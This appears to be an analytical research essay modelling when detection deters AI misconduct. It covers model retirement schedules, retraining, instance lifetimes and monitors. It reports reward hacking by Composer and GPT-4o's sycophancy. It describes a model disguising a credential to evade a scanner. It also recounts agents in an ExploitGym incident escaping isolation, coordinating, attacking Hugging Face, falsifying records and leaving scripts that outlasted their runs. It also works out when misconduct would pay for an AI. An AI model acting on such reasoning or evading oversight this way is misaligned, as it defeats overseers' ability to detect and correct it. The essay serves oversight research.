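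The Kaplan–Meier estimate is a standard survival analysis method for such data. For each age, it calculates the share of versions reaching that age that were retired then. It stops counting a version when its record ends, without treating it as retired. For these 28 versions, it gives a median life of 427 days, but that figure combines the longer-lived Claude 3 models with newer ones. The six versions launched since February 2025 that have retirement dates last 360 to 427 days, with an average of 392. Including Haiku 4.5 at its minimum of 474 days raises the average to 404.

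The forum post *Future agents shouldn't care about being undeployed for misbehavior* puts the median lifetime of OpenAI and Anthropic models, taken together, at about a year and a half, and says both companies now retire models much faster. The older GPT-4 versions, which lasted three years or more, help explain why the median is longer than recent models' lifetimes.

### Supersession and the lead in capability

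From Claude Opus 4.5 to Opus 5.5, Anthropic released new Opus models at intervals of 73, 70, 42, 57 and 60 days, an average of about 60. OpenAI's main releases from GPT-5 to GPT-6.2 Astra came at a similar pace, averaging 67 days apart with gaps of 29 to 97 days, according to endoflife.date's launch dates. Opus 4.5 was the newest Opus for 73 days and will retire 351 days after its successor's release.

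An older version can remain available when hardly anyone uses it. *OpenAI to Retire GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 Models in February 2026* (2026) reports that GPT-4o had 0.1% of daily traffic when OpenAI decided to remove it from ChatGPT's menu. OpenAI kept it available through the API.

Epoch AI measures how long a model leads its Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score. GPT-4 led for about a year after March 2023. The second-longest lead, by OpenAI's o1, lasted a little over three months. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports that the lead changed hands 17 times between early 2024 and July 2026, and that the median stay at the top was about seven weeks.

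Which clock matters depends on what a version values. If it values being run at all, it loses that at retirement. If it values being the model most users get by default, it loses that when it is superseded. If it values the work that goes to the most capable model, it loses that when another model, possibly from a rival company, overtakes it. The table converts each clock into discount factors, assuming for now a constant hazard and no pure time preference. In the running example, the longest detection lag that still deters misconduct is a quarter of the expected life.

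| What the version values | Expected life | Weight on a payoff 1 day ahead | 90 days ahead | 1 year ahead | Longest detection lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Being run at all | 400 days | 0.998 | 0.80 | 0.40 | 100 days |
| Being the default | 60 days | 0.983 | 0.22 | 0.002 | 15 days |
| Being the most capable | 50 days | 0.980 | 0.17 | 0.0007 | 12.5 days |

An overseer who takes three weeks to notice misconduct would therefore deter a version that cares about being run, but not one that cares only about being the default. In the last row, the overseer can take away only what comes with the lead, such as the hardest and most sensitive assignments, because withdrawing trust doesn't make a model less capable. Most versions never lead the index, so they have nothing of this kind to lose.

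A version could also value several of these at once. Suppose half its stake comes from being run and half from being the default. When a newer version becomes the default, the stake falls from 1 to 0.5. If the temptation is still 4, the longest tolerable lag drops to an eighth of the expected remaining life, which is 50 days if the version is expected to last another 400 days.

The temptation may fall too, because a version with few users has fewer chances to misbehave. If stake and temptation both shrink in proportion to use, their ratio stays the same, but the version would gain from misconduct now, while use is high, and bear the penalty later, when use is low. A steady decline in use therefore adds to the effective replacement hazard. If use falls by 1% a day, a version with a 400-day expected life has the same discount rate as one with an 80-day expected life and steady use, and the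 longest tolerable lag falls from 100 days to 20.

### Why a constant hazard misdescribes retirement

The Claude data contradict a constant hazard, under which a version would be as likely to retire in its first week as in its fiftieth. The standard estimate under a constant hazard divides total time in service by the number of retirements. For the 28 versions, that is 8,093 days divided by 11, or an expected life of 736 days, which is longer than ten of the eleven completed lifetimes. At that rate, Anthropic should have retired about nine versions before they were 360 days old, but it retired none that early.

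For each active version, Anthropic publishes the earliest date it might be retired, usually the first anniversary of its launch. On 3 December 2026, Opus 5.5 was 72 days old and had at least 293 days left. After the earliest date, Anthropic still gives 60 days' notice before retiring a version. The chance of scheduled retirement within the next two months is therefore close to zero until Anthropic gives notice, and then the version's last day is known.

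A developer may keep a model available after the earliest retirement date it has announced. OpenAI said it would retire the March 2023 version of GPT-4 in June 2024 at the earliest, and kept it for another 21 months. The website endoflife.date says support for Haiku 4.5 ended on 15 October 2026, its earliest possible retirement date, but Anthropic still listed the model as active in December.

OpenAI promises at least six months' notice before retiring generally available models and at least three for specialised variants such as chat models. Preview models may get as little as two weeks. OpenAI announced the retirement of GPT-5.3 Chat 66 days after releasing it, so the model had a known end date for more than half the time it was available. OpenAI doesn't always appear to keep to these notice periods. In October 2026 it gave three months' notice for GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, and a poster on its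 community forum complained that this was "without required notice".

Google's retirement dates are less predictable. Google Cloud listed Gemini 2.5 Pro for retirement no earlier than 16 October 2026. Users in the forum thread *Gemini-2.5-pro returns "no longer available to new users"* then found that the announced shutdown date had disappeared. In September Google restricted the 2.5 models to existing users but said they were not deprecated, meaning it had not announced their retirement. Six weeks later it gave 29 days' notice that it would retire 2.5 Pro. The timing of retirement in such cases is closer to random, although two launches of Flash models within three weeks would have been a good sign that Gemini 3.7 Flash was nearing its end.

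Supersession is also more regular than a constant hazard implies. If the hazard were constant and the mean gap between Opus releases were 60 days, the standard deviation would also be about 60 days, but it is actually about 12. An Opus version can be expected to remain the newest for a month or more, after which its chance of being superseded rises rapidly. But developers rarely announce launches months ahead, so supersession, unlike retirement, seldom has a known date.

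A new version can still be removed suddenly. OpenAI reserves the right to shorten its notice periods for safety or compliance reasons. In June 2026, according to ProPakistani, Anthropic suspended access to Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after a US government directive. Anthropic lists both as active again, so this was an interruption rather than a retirement.

The near-certainty of a first year in service also affects how well removal works as a punishment. *Future agents shouldn't care about being undeployed for misbehavior* responds to OpenAI's decision to stop running a model involved in the attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The post argues that removal adds little to a version's expected losses, since developers soon retire nearly all versions anyway. This is persuasive for internal research checkpoints, which probably run for much less time than public models, but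 less so for Opus 5.5, which would lose at least 293 days of service if Anthropic removed it on 3 December. Opus 4.5, due to retire in January, would lose only 50 days if removed on the same date.

### When misconduct pays before a known end date

Suppose a version has been told that it will retire in s days and faces no other risk of replacement. The overseer is committed to grim trigger and, as before, discovers ongoing misconduct at the constant rate q = 1/D.

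Let V(s) be the value to the version of still having the overseer's trust with s days left. One more day of misconduct brings g, and carries a chance q of losing V(s). Misconduct therefore pays when

g > q · V(s).

Early on, V(s) is large and the version complies. As the end approaches, V(s) shrinks towards zero, so at some point misconduct must become worthwhile and stay so. From that point the version collects k + g a day until the overseer discovers the misconduct or the version retires, which is worth

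V(s) = (k + g) · D · (1 − exp(−s/D)).

Substituting this into the condition and writing q as 1/D gives

s < D · ln(1 + g/k).

In the running example g/k is 4, so misconduct becomes worthwhile ln 5, or about 1.6, detection lags before retirement. If the overseer takes 30 days on average to discover misconduct, this window is the last 48 days. It grows slowly with the temptation, from 0.7 lags at g/k = 1 to 2.4 at g/k = 10 and 4.6 at g/k = 100.

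The next table compares a constant hazard with a fixed retirement date. The model lasts 400 days on average in the middle column and exactly 400 days in the last.

| Average detection lag | Constant hazard, expected life of 400 days | Known retirement on day 400 |
|---|---|---|
| 7 days | Complies throughout | Misbehaves in the last 11 days |
| 30 days | Complies throughout | Misbehaves in the last 48 days |
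| 100 days | Breaks even | Misbehaves in the last 161 days |
| 120 days | Misbehaves from the start | Misbehaves in the last 193 days |
| 250 days | Misbehaves from the start | Misbehaves from the start |

Assuming a constant hazard therefore overstates deterrence when overseers are fast and understates it when they are slow. With a 30-day lag, the assumption fails to predict the misconduct just before retirement. With a 120-day lag, it predicts misconduct from the first day, although a version with a known retirement date would comply for its first 207 days.

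A version that starts misbehaving when the window opens will more likely than not lose the overseer's trust. The chance of discovery before retirement is g/(g + k), or 80% in the running example, whatever the detection lag. Misbehaving is still worthwhile for the version because it has so little time left to lose. If discovery always took exactly D days, the window would shrink to D days, but the version would retire before anyone found out.

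Misconduct that pays only once can become attractive much earlier. The expected loss from a single act with s days left is

k · (s − D · (1 − exp(−s/D))),

which is roughly k · (s − D) when s is several times D. If the act is worth 100 days of good standing and the average lag is 30 days, it pays at any time in the last 130 days or so. In the final days even a small gain is enough, because the loss falls with the square of the time left.

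### Why trust can unravel

So far the overseer has trusted the version until it found evidence of misconduct, but the overseer can do the same calculation. If it expects misconduct in the last 48 days, and prefers withholding trust to trusting a version that misbehaves, it will withdraw trust 48 days before retirement, whatever the version has done.

The version's good standing then ends on day 352 instead of day 400. Misconduct now becomes worthwhile 48 days before that, on day 304, so the overseer should withdraw trust then. Each step removes another 48 days, and after nine steps none of the 400 days are left. This is the backward induction that Nash described. The detection lag sets the size of each step, so faster detection makes the steps smaller and more numerous, but they still remove all 400 days.

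Before the retirement notice, a version has an earliest possible retirement date but no latest one, so there is no last day to reason backwards from. The notice sets that day. If neither side is committed, reasoning back from it undermines trust on every day since the notice, so the relationship effectively ends when the notice is given. For GPT-5 that would have been day 308 out of 491, and for GPT-5.3 Chat day 66 out of 160.

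Full unravelling requires each side to be sure that the other is rational. *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma* (Kreps, Milgrom and colleagues, 1982) showed that a small doubt about this can sustain cooperation in a long but finite game, and Fudenberg and Maskin later generalised the result. A developer can also commit itself, for example by publishing a rule that a version keeps its permissions until it breaks a specific condition. Such a promise is credible if the developer would lose something later by breaking it.

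Tessera and Janus (2025), in *On Deprecations*, argue that the game between developers and models continues across generations, because each new model learns from text about how developers treated earlier ones. The developer therefore has a reason to honour its commitment to a retiring version, and may keep trusting it, to protect its reputation with the next. But the retiring version still gains from misconduct in its last 1.6 lags unless it cares about what happens afterwards. Tessera and Janus also object that the developer becomes an unreliable partner when it retires models for cost or convenience, regardless of how they have behaved. The objection holds in the running model to the extent that good conduct can't prevent such retirements, so they give a version no reason to comply.

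### What longer notice does

Suppose again that the overseer is committed. Once a version has been given its retirement date, it enters a final period in which it has little to lose. But if notice is promised, a version that has not yet received it is guaranteed some further time in service, so it has more to lose now. Which effect is stronger depends on how long versions last.

Let notices arrive at a constant rate, after M days on average, and let retirement follow N days later. If N is at least 1.6 detection lags, a version that hasn't received notice always has enough time left to make compliance worthwhile. It complies until the notice and for some time after it, then misbehaves in the last 1.6 lags. If N is shorter, the version misbehaves from the day of the notice. Before then, in the running example, it complies only if

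M/D ≥ 5 · exp(−N/D) − 1.

With no notice, N is zero and the condition becomes M ≥ 4D, the usual limit of a quarter of the expected life. Longer notice lowers the right-hand side, which reaches zero when N is 1.6 times the lag.

Announcing a retirement date can weaken deterrence. With a detection lag of 30 days, a version that has an expected life of 400 days and gets no notice complies until it is retired, because nothing signals that retirement is near. If the developer gives 60 days' notice, the version misbehaves in the last 48 days.

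Advance notice of retirement weakens deterrence for long-lived versions but strengthens it for short-lived ones. The two Gemini Flash models that Google rerouted in October 2026 had lasted 99 days on average. With an expected life of 100 days and no notice, a version misbehaves from the start, because detection takes 30 days and a quarter of its life is only 25. If the developer promises 60 days' notice within the same expected life, the version complies until 48 days before it retires.

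Notice longer than 1.6 times the lag has no further effect as long as the overseer stays committed. With a 30-day lag, a version would misbehave for the same length of time under OpenAI's six months' notice as under Anthropic's 60 days. With a 60-day lag, the window is 97 days, so a long-lived version would misbehave for 60 days under Anthropic's notice and 97 under OpenAI's. If the overseer isn't committed, each extra day of notice adds a day without trust.

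Customers need notice of a retirement, so developers are unlikely to retire versions by surprise just to deter misconduct. They can instead change the oversight when they announce the retirement. To keep the window within a week, the overseer would have to cut the average lag to about four days for the rest of the version's service. Removing the permissions that make misconduct most rewarding also helps, but less, because the window depends on the logarithm of the temptation, g. Cutting g from 4 to 1 shortens the window from 1.6 lags to 0.7, whereas cutting the lag by the same factor shortens the window to a quarter of its length.

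## Models retrained while in service

Customers can use a model's name until its retirement date, but the weights behind the name may change many times before then. Cursor, which makes a code editor with built-in AI, can replace the weights of its coding model, Composer, about every five hours. If each set of weights counts as a separate AI, its expected life is five hours, and in the running example an overseer would have to discover misconduct within 75 minutes on average. If Composer counts as the same AI throughout, the updates don't shorten its life.

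### How Cursor updates Composer

*Improving Composer through real-time RL*, a March 2026 Cursor post by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes a loop of reinforcement learning on real use. Each cycle draws on billions of tokens, the word fragments that language models read and write. The Cursor editor records how users respond to the checkpoint in service, and Cursor turns those responses into rewards. Cursor then calculates how to adjust all the weights, applies the changes and tests the new checkpoint, including on its own benchmark, CursorBench. If the tests show no significant decline, Cursor puts the new checkpoint into service and repeats the loop.

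Cursor mostly trains Composer in simulated coding environments, which reproduce a computer well but a user badly. Training on real use avoids that problem. Because the cycle is short, the training data also come from the model Cursor is training, or one very close to it. With older data, training would be harder and more likely to push a behaviour past the point where it helps.

Cursor measured the effect on Composer 1.5 with an A/B test, which gives different versions to different users. Composer's edits stayed in the users' code 2.28% more often, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%, and response times fell by 10.3%. Jackson and colleagues don't report how many updates produced these changes, so the figures don't show the effect of a single update.

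Cursor first used the method on Tab, its autocomplete model, which handles over 400 million requests a day. In September 2025, Cursor reported that a new Tab model made 21% fewer suggestions and had a 28% higher acceptance rate. At that time, Cursor could release a Tab checkpoint and gather the user data for the next round of training within two hours.

### Names that outlast their weights

OpenAI also changes the weights behind some of its chat models, but over weeks instead of hours. Its API offers a model name, chat-latest, that points to a model currently in use in ChatGPT. According to its *Changelog*, OpenAI introduced the name on 5 May 2026 and changed what it pointed to on 28 May, 24 June, 6 August and 7 October, an average of 39 days apart. Some of these changes may have brought in a different model instead of a retrained one, because in August OpenAI widened the definition from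 its latest "Instant" model to the latest model available to paying subscribers. OpenAI's *Chat Latest* page lists no dated version, so customers can't stay with one set of weights.

GPT-4o went through six general updates under one name between August 2024 and April 2025, according to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*. They came 51 days apart on average. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the last one made the model sycophantic. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began rolling out the update on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. By Sunday the problem was clear, and late that night the company changed the model's instructions. On Monday 28 April it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

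The faulty version lasted about five days, and then the version it had replaced came back. A developer that keeps its old weights can reverse an update, so the earlier version isn't always gone for good. In June 2025 OpenAI also withdrew a version of its o4-mini model after less than a week, because automated monitoring had found more content that needed flagging.

### When an update counts as a replacement

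An update may preserve most of what an AI values and change the rest. Call the fraction that survives the *carry-over share*, c. After n updates, c^n is left. If updates arrive at random at a rate λ, the expected share left after a time t is

exp(−λ(1 − c)t).

The effective hazard is therefore λ(1 − c). An update counts as a full replacement at c = 0 and makes no difference at c = 1. Cursor's updates are probably more regular than this formula assumes, but that matters little when c is close to 1.

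With an update every five hours, the expected life is 5/(1 − c) hours. In the running example, detection deters misconduct only if it comes within a quarter of that time.

| Carry-over share per update, c | Expected life | Longest detection lag | Share left after 39 days (186 updates) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 hours | 75 minutes | None |
| 0.9 | 50 hours | 12.5 hours | Almost none |
| 0.99 | 21 days | 5 days | 15% |
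| 0.999 | 208 days | 52 days | 83% |

An overseer who takes two weeks to discover misconduct could deter it only if c were at least 0.9963. At c = 0.99, the AI would misbehave even though each update would change only 1% of what it values.

The release schedule doesn't show what c is. If OpenAI updated its model every 39 days and each update preserved 83% of what the AI valued, the AI would lose as much in 39 days as it would from 186 of Cursor's updates at c = 0.999. A developer who splits one large update into many small ones makes λ much higher but doesn't necessarily change the AI any faster.

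The value of c also depends on what the AI cares about. For an AI that cares only about keeping its exact weights in service, c is zero. If it cares about the work and permissions that users give to Composer, c is close to 1, because the next checkpoint inherits them. If it cares about some goal in the world, c depends on how much training changes that goal.

Some of what an AI values may also survive outside the weights. According to the *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), by Cursor's research team, the weights could change in the middle of a task during Composer 2's training, and the new weights then continued from the text the old ones had produced. A plan in that text could survive even a large change to the weights.

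At c = 0, an overseer might still meet the 75-minute limit for faults that users can see. Jackson and colleagues report that feedback on an edit usually arrives within an hour. They expect it to take longer as Composer does more work in the background and users return only every few hours or less often. Misconduct that users can't see would take even longer to detect.

Named releases add a second hazard. Techzine's *Cursor's advanced AI coding model has Chinese origins* reported the release of Composer 2 on 20 March 2026, and The Indian Express' *Cursor launches Composer 2.5 model for long-running AI coding tasks* (2026) dates Composer 2.5 to 18 May, 59 days later. If there were a new release every 59 days and each kept nothing the AI valued, the expected life would fall from 208 days to 46, and the longest lag would fall from 52 days to 11.5.

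Composer 2 and Composer 2.5 probably share some dispositions, because Cursor built both on the same open model, Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.5, according to its post *Introducing Composer 2.5*. A disposition already present in Kimi K2.5 could have survived in both, but one that arose only while Cursor was training Composer 2 would be in Composer 2.5 only if the later training produced it again.

A high carry-over share supports deterrence only if the penalty carries over too. Suppose Cursor restored full trust with each new checkpoint, on the grounds that it had fixed the problem. The penalty would then last about five hours, and the longest lag would again be 75 minutes, even at c = 0.999.

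### What an update changes

The GPT-4o case is good evidence that one update can noticeably change a disposition without the developer foreseeing it. In OpenAI's tests before launch, the standard evaluations generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy and released it anyway. Each Composer checkpoint also has to pass tests before release, but it could still differ from the last one in something the tests don't cover. An observer therefore can't infer a high c from steady test scores.

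A change in behaviour doesn't prove that c is low, either. On the Sunday night OpenAI reduced much of the harm by rewriting the *system prompt*, the standing instructions that a model receives before a conversation. This changed the model's behaviour but not its weights, so whatever goals they encoded presumably stayed the same. Retraining might also change a model's manner without changing its goals. Two checkpoints with different goals may behave alike until a situation brings those goals into conflict. The changes of 2% to 3% in how users received Composer's work are compatible with a carry-over share near 1 or well below it.

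Measuring c would be hard even with a good test of goals, because some updates may erase much more than others. If 999 updates in 1,000 left the AI's goals intact and one overwrote them completely, the average carry-over share would be 0.999, and a risk-neutral AI should discount exactly as it would if every update removed a tenth of a percent of its goals. But an evaluator who compared the goals before and after each of 100 updates would have about a 90% chance of finding no change at all.

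This evidence also doesn't show whether the models have lasting goals. OpenAI and Cursor measured their models' behavior, and c is defined only for an AI that values something beyond the current response.

### Selection by training

Cursor can update Composer on much the same schedule regardless of how Composer behaves, but what each update changes depends on that behaviour. OpenAI explains in its account of the GPT-4o update that in reinforcement learning, the developer rates a model's responses and adjusts the weights to make highly rated responses more likely and poorly rated ones less likely. This process, *selection by training*, works even on a system that never plans ahead. Deterrence requires no change to the weights, but it works only on a system that foresees a loss and acts to avoid it.

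Jackson and colleagues give two examples of *reward hacking*, in which a model earns reward in a way its developer didn't intend. One involves Cursor's model Composer, which uses tools to read files and run commands. Cursor originally discarded any training example with an incorrect tool call. Composer then began to make broken calls on tasks it was likely to fail, which avoided the negative reward. Cursor stopped this by counting broken calls as negative examples.

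The second example was harder to see. Part of the reward depended on the edits Composer made, so a risky edit could lower the reward but a clarifying question could not. Composer began asking questions instead of making risky edits. Cursor wants it to ask when a request is ambiguous, but under this reward the shift would have continued unchecked and the editing rate would have fallen steeply. Cursor noticed the trend in its monitoring and changed the reward.

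Selection during training explains Composer's first trick without any planning by the model, although Jackson and colleagues write that Composer "figured out" the trick. On hard tasks, attempts with valid tool calls often received a negative reward, so training made them less likely. Attempts with broken calls received zero reward and became relatively more common.

A small calculation shows how the conditions for selection differ from those for deterrence. Let misconduct that nobody notices earn u more reward than honest work, let misconduct that somebody notices earn v less, and let p be the share noticed before the developer assigns the reward. Training strengthens the misconduct if

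(1 − p)u > pv,

or p < u/(u + v). If u and v are equal, Cursor must notice more than half of the cases. If the penalty is nine times the gain, it must notice more than a tenth. The AI's expected life and discount factor don't appear in this condition, because the AI isn't weighing up its future.

Frequent updates speed up selection both for and against faults. Once Cursor recognises a fault, it can penalise the behaviour in the next training cycle and have a corrected checkpoint in service within hours. But if Cursor takes three weeks to recognise the fault, about 100 updates may already have strengthened it. Later training can still remove the fault by penalising it, even though the checkpoints that first showed it have been replaced. This is an advantage over deterrence, which can't work on a version after its replacement.

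Jackson and colleagues argue that reward hacking is a bigger risk when a model is trained on real use, but also harder to get away with. In a simulation, a model that cheats gets a higher score, whereas real users complain when the work is bad. Each attempted hack becomes "a bug report" that helps Cursor improve the training. The argument is convincing for broken tool calls, which leave the user's task undone, but much less so for misconduct that users like or never discover.

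Sycophancy is an example of misconduct that users may reward. OpenAI added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's answers. It believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. In an earlier explanation, which Willison (2025) quotes, OpenAI admitted that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". More user ratings of the same kind would probably have made the problem worse.

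### When retraining is also a penalty

Retraining after misconduct can also deter an AI that does plan ahead and wants to keep its goals. Losing those goals then counts toward the stake, k, as removal for misconduct does. The strength of the deterrent depends on how much the corrective update changes them.

If the overseer responds to misconduct by withdrawing all trust, the AI with c = 0.999 and an expected life of 208 days loses everything it could still have gained, and a lag of up to 52 days is short enough to deter it. If the overseer keeps trusting the AI and only trains the misconduct away, and the AI loses 1% of what it values as a result, the longest lag that deters it falls to about 12.5 hours. A precise correction can therefore work very well as selection while providing almost no deterrence.

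Cursor has worked to make its corrections more precise. While training Composer 2.5, Cursor inserted short hints where the model had gone wrong, such as a list of the available tools just before it called one that didn't exist. The hint made a valid call more likely, and Cursor then trained the model to give similar probabilities at that point without the hint. The method targets one mistake in a task that may contain hundreds of tool calls, though it may still have side effects elsewhere.

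The prospect of retraining also gives a planning AI a reason to hide misconduct. In Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*, Federico Cassano, the research lead on Composer 2, says the model can sometimes tell a simulated environment from a real one, and behaves differently during training than in production. This ability protects the model less when Cursor trains on real use, because the model's conduct in production then affects the next update. But a planning AI could still save misconduct for work where it expects no feedback.

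A developer could test for deterrence by telling the model that its next update will come much later than usual, while leaving its weights and rewards unchanged. If the model then behaves better, it is probably taking its future into account, since selection can't have changed it in the meantime.

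## Single instances that last minutes to days

Most instances end within minutes or hours. If such an instance cares only about what it gets before it ends, the prospect of an overseer finding its misconduct the next day will not deter it.

### What ends an instance

An instance usually ends because the task is finished or the user leaves. *SWE-Journey* (2026), a benchmark in which coding assistants work with a simulated user, allows for both and also limits each session to three times as many turns as subtasks. Most of the real users' coding sessions in *SWE-chat* (2026) went well, but in the 50 with the lowest ratings, users often left before the agent had produced anything useful.

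A session can also end because it gets too long. A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, called its *context*, and a long session fills it up. In the 11,579 sessions that *Programming by Chat* (2026) analyses, developers seem to have started new sessions to clear the context and carried on with the same task. Whoever runs the agent can also stop the process at any time or give it a budget that runs out.

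### How long instances last

In *A Controlled Study of Models, Skills, Feedback, and Curriculum in Agentic Robotics* (2026), coding agents had up to two hours per session, but with most models the median session lasted 3 to 12 minutes. DeepSeek V4 was the exception at 29 minutes. Its success rate rose by 6 points, less than the 20 points GPT-6 Sol gained in sessions of about three minutes.

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports how long turns last in Claude Code, the company's coding agent. A turn lasts from when Claude starts working until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted by the user. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds. The 99.9th percentile rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026. A session can contain many turns, so an instance can last longer than any one turn. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment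 in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes models that may work on their own for hours, days or weeks.

The table uses the running example's limit of a quarter of the expected life. For the robotics sessions, it estimates the mean as 1.44 times the median, which assumes a constant hazard.

| Instance | Expected life | Longest average detection lag |
|---|---|---|
| Robotics session, shortest median (3.0 minutes) | 4.3 minutes | 65 seconds |
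| Robotics session, DeepSeek V4 (29 minutes) | 42 minutes | 10 minutes |
| One-hour task | 1 hour | 15 minutes |
| Three-day run | 3 days | 18 hours |
| Two-week run | 14 days | 3.5 days |

The *time horizon* published by the research organisation METR is better known but unsuitable here, because it measures how difficult a task is rather than how long an agent runs. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines it as the length of task, measured by how long a human expert takes, at which an agent should succeed half the time. Agents are typically several times faster than people on tasks they complete. If an agent needs one hour for work that takes a person five, treating the five hours as its lifetime would allow a detection lag of 75 minutes, when the real limit is 15 minutes.

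### Checks during a run and reviews after it

A review that starts after the run has ended can't cut the run short. In the model, the detection rate during the run is then zero, so no stake is large enough to deter an instance that values only what it gets while running. The review can still help the overseer repair the damage, and the developer can use it to train the behaviour out of later checkpoints.

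OpenAI came to rely more on checks during the run after problems with an internal model trained for long tasks. Its earlier safeguards mostly judged one action at a time, so they could miss an unacceptable sequence of steps that each looked acceptable. In one case a scanner blocked the model from using a credential, and the model disguised the credential so the scanner no longer recognised it. OpenAI paused access to the model and added a monitor that follows the whole run. The monitor can pause the session and alert the user, who decides whether to continue.

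Such a monitor could easily meet a 15-minute limit, but it also has to recognise the misconduct. Suppose it stops some kinds of misconduct immediately and never detects the rest, and the instance can't tell which kind its own is. In the running example, the monitor must then recognise at least 80% of cases. If it takes five minutes on average to stop the cases it recognises, the minimum rises to 87%. When OpenAI replayed situations in which the model had misbehaved, the new safeguards caught considerably more than the old ones had, though OpenAI didn't give a percentage. It judged everything they missed to be of low severity.

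False alarms matter more for short runs because the monitor has to act on less evidence. If an instance has an expected life of one hour and detection takes 10 minutes, it complies only if false alarms end fewer than one such run every two hours of operation. Pausing flagged instances instead of stopping them makes it easier to stay below that rate, since the user can let an innocent instance continue.

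People also check agents during a task, though less closely when the task is harder. Anthropic estimated that 87% of the actions its models took through the API on the simplest tasks had some human involvement, compared with 67% on complex ones. In Claude Code, experienced users approved all actions in advance in over 40% of sessions, about twice the share among new users. They also interrupted more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5%, so they were still paying attention, though an interruption comes after the agent has started to act.

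A review after the run can deter an instance if the instance's payoff depends on the review. If the instance cares about its final score, and the reviewer reads the logs before giving that score, the instance still has something to lose when it stops working. The overseer then has until the payoff to find the misconduct, and the payoff may come long after the run ends.

### Ends that an agent can see or change

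A constant hazard rate is a poor model of when tasks end, because an agent can often tell when its task is close to ending. For example, it may have only one failing test left to fix, or it may know how much of its budget remains.

The Claude Code figures don't fit a constant hazard either. With a median turn of 45 seconds, a constant hazard would put the 99.9th percentile at about seven and a half minutes, but the observed value was six times as long. Many short turns and a few very long ones produce this pattern, so a turn that has already lasted ten minutes will probably last much longer. An agent's expected remaining life may therefore grow early in a run and shrink as the task nears completion.

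The earlier result for known retirement dates also applies to the end of a task. If an agent knows that its run will last exactly an hour, it benefits from misconduct during a final period 1.6 times as long as the detection lag. This period is eight minutes for a five-minute lag and 24 minutes for a 15-minute lag. If the lag is more than 37 minutes, the agent benefits from misconduct from the start.

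Unlike a version awaiting retirement, an agent can often choose when its run ends. It can save a forbidden act for last and then submit its work before the monitor has time to react. A check at the moment of submission can deter this if the agent still has a goal that depends on passing. An agent that values being in operation also has a reason to prolong its run by working slowly or inventing further steps, because finishing the task honestly would end it. Time and turn limits cap what it can gain this way, but they also let it know in advance when its run will end.

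### What outlasts an instance

Work often continues after the instance that started it has ended. *Codified Context* (2026) describes a software project that used 283 sessions over 70 days, or about four a day. The sessions drew on shared files that described the project and defined specialist agents for it, so a new session could start with much of what the project had already established. Of the 757 classifiable calls to other agents, 57% went to these specialists.

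Memory files, logs and shared workspaces can all pass on information in this way, but they lengthen an instance's horizon only if it values what its successors will get or achieve. For example, a note about where the tests are stored helps the next instance, but the instance that wrote it may not care.

If it does, the carry-over share from the previous section applies to instances too. Suppose instances last an hour on average and each successor preserves 99% of what the last one valued. The effective life is then 100 hours, and the longest detection lag rises from 15 minutes to 25 hours. As with retraining, the penalty must also carry over, so an overseer would have to restrict the whole project's permissions rather than only close the session.

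Shared memory can also change the goals of later instances. *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs*, an analysis that Redwood Research itself calls speculative, warns that one instance might adopt an ambitious goal, by chance or because somebody gave it an ambitious task, and pass the goal on through persistent memory or shared context. This would need to happen only once for the goal to spread.

### The Hugging Face incident

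In July 2026 OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents, many of them for several days, on ExploitGym, a test of whether AI can exploit software flaws it is given. Some agents had tasks that nobody could solve by the permitted method. OpenAI meant to isolate the agents from each other, but while looking for ways to cheat, they noticed each other's activity in a shared system, and one set up a message board there. By 13 July about 1,200 agents had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files on it, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). About 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, mainly to learn how ExploitGym scored their work.

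The investigators read raw reasoning from about 1,300 runs, but there was so much that they left most of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved. The overall course of events is well documented, but counts of the agents' motives are less reliable.

An agent that cares only about its score and can't solve its task honestly has no stake in complying, so k/g is zero and even immediate detection wouldn't deter it, however many days it has left. ExploitGym's developers estimate that 30–40% of the targets can't be solved honestly.

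The agents did respond to a review they expected after the run. Within hours they worked out a forbidden shortcut to the answers, but they wrongly believed that a scorer would read their records and disqualify them for using it. Many then spent their time looking for ways to disguise what they had done. About 7% of the records contained small falsifications, which appear to have been tests. Expecting a review gave the agents a reason to tamper with the evidence as well as to avoid the shortcut.

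The board carried information past the end of a run. About ten hours after the board opened, the agent that founded it handed its notes to a newcomer with the same task and a much larger remaining budget. Technical resets sometimes returned an agent's memory to an earlier state, so agents stored backups on the board. Some agents also left scripts that would report to the board after the agents had submitted their work and stopped running.

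But the agents could start exchanging messages without inherited information. Agents in earlier runs had used a similar board, which OpenAI says it erased on 6 July. New runs began the next evening, and within about 20 hours agents were exchanging messages again. The instances had the same or similar weights and faced similar tasks, which was apparently enough for them to rediscover the idea.

It is harder to tell whether the board also lengthened the agents' horizons. Several risked their own tasks in experiments that could help only others. Organisers looked for volunteers with little budget left, which would make sense if such agents had less to lose. Many volunteers also believed they had already disqualified themselves. One agent with a very large remaining budget hesitated, then concluded that its own prospects were close to zero and agreed to end its run early. But the agent that first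 proposed the reporting scripts removed its own shortly before submitting, because it judged the risk to its score too high.

This pattern suggests that many agents cared somewhat about the others but gave more weight to their own scores while they had a chance of passing. METR also mentions a simpler explanation. OpenAI had trained agents to collaborate in certain cases, and the agents may have treated messages on the board as instructions. An agent that follows a request from the board isn't necessarily weighing what will happen after its own run.

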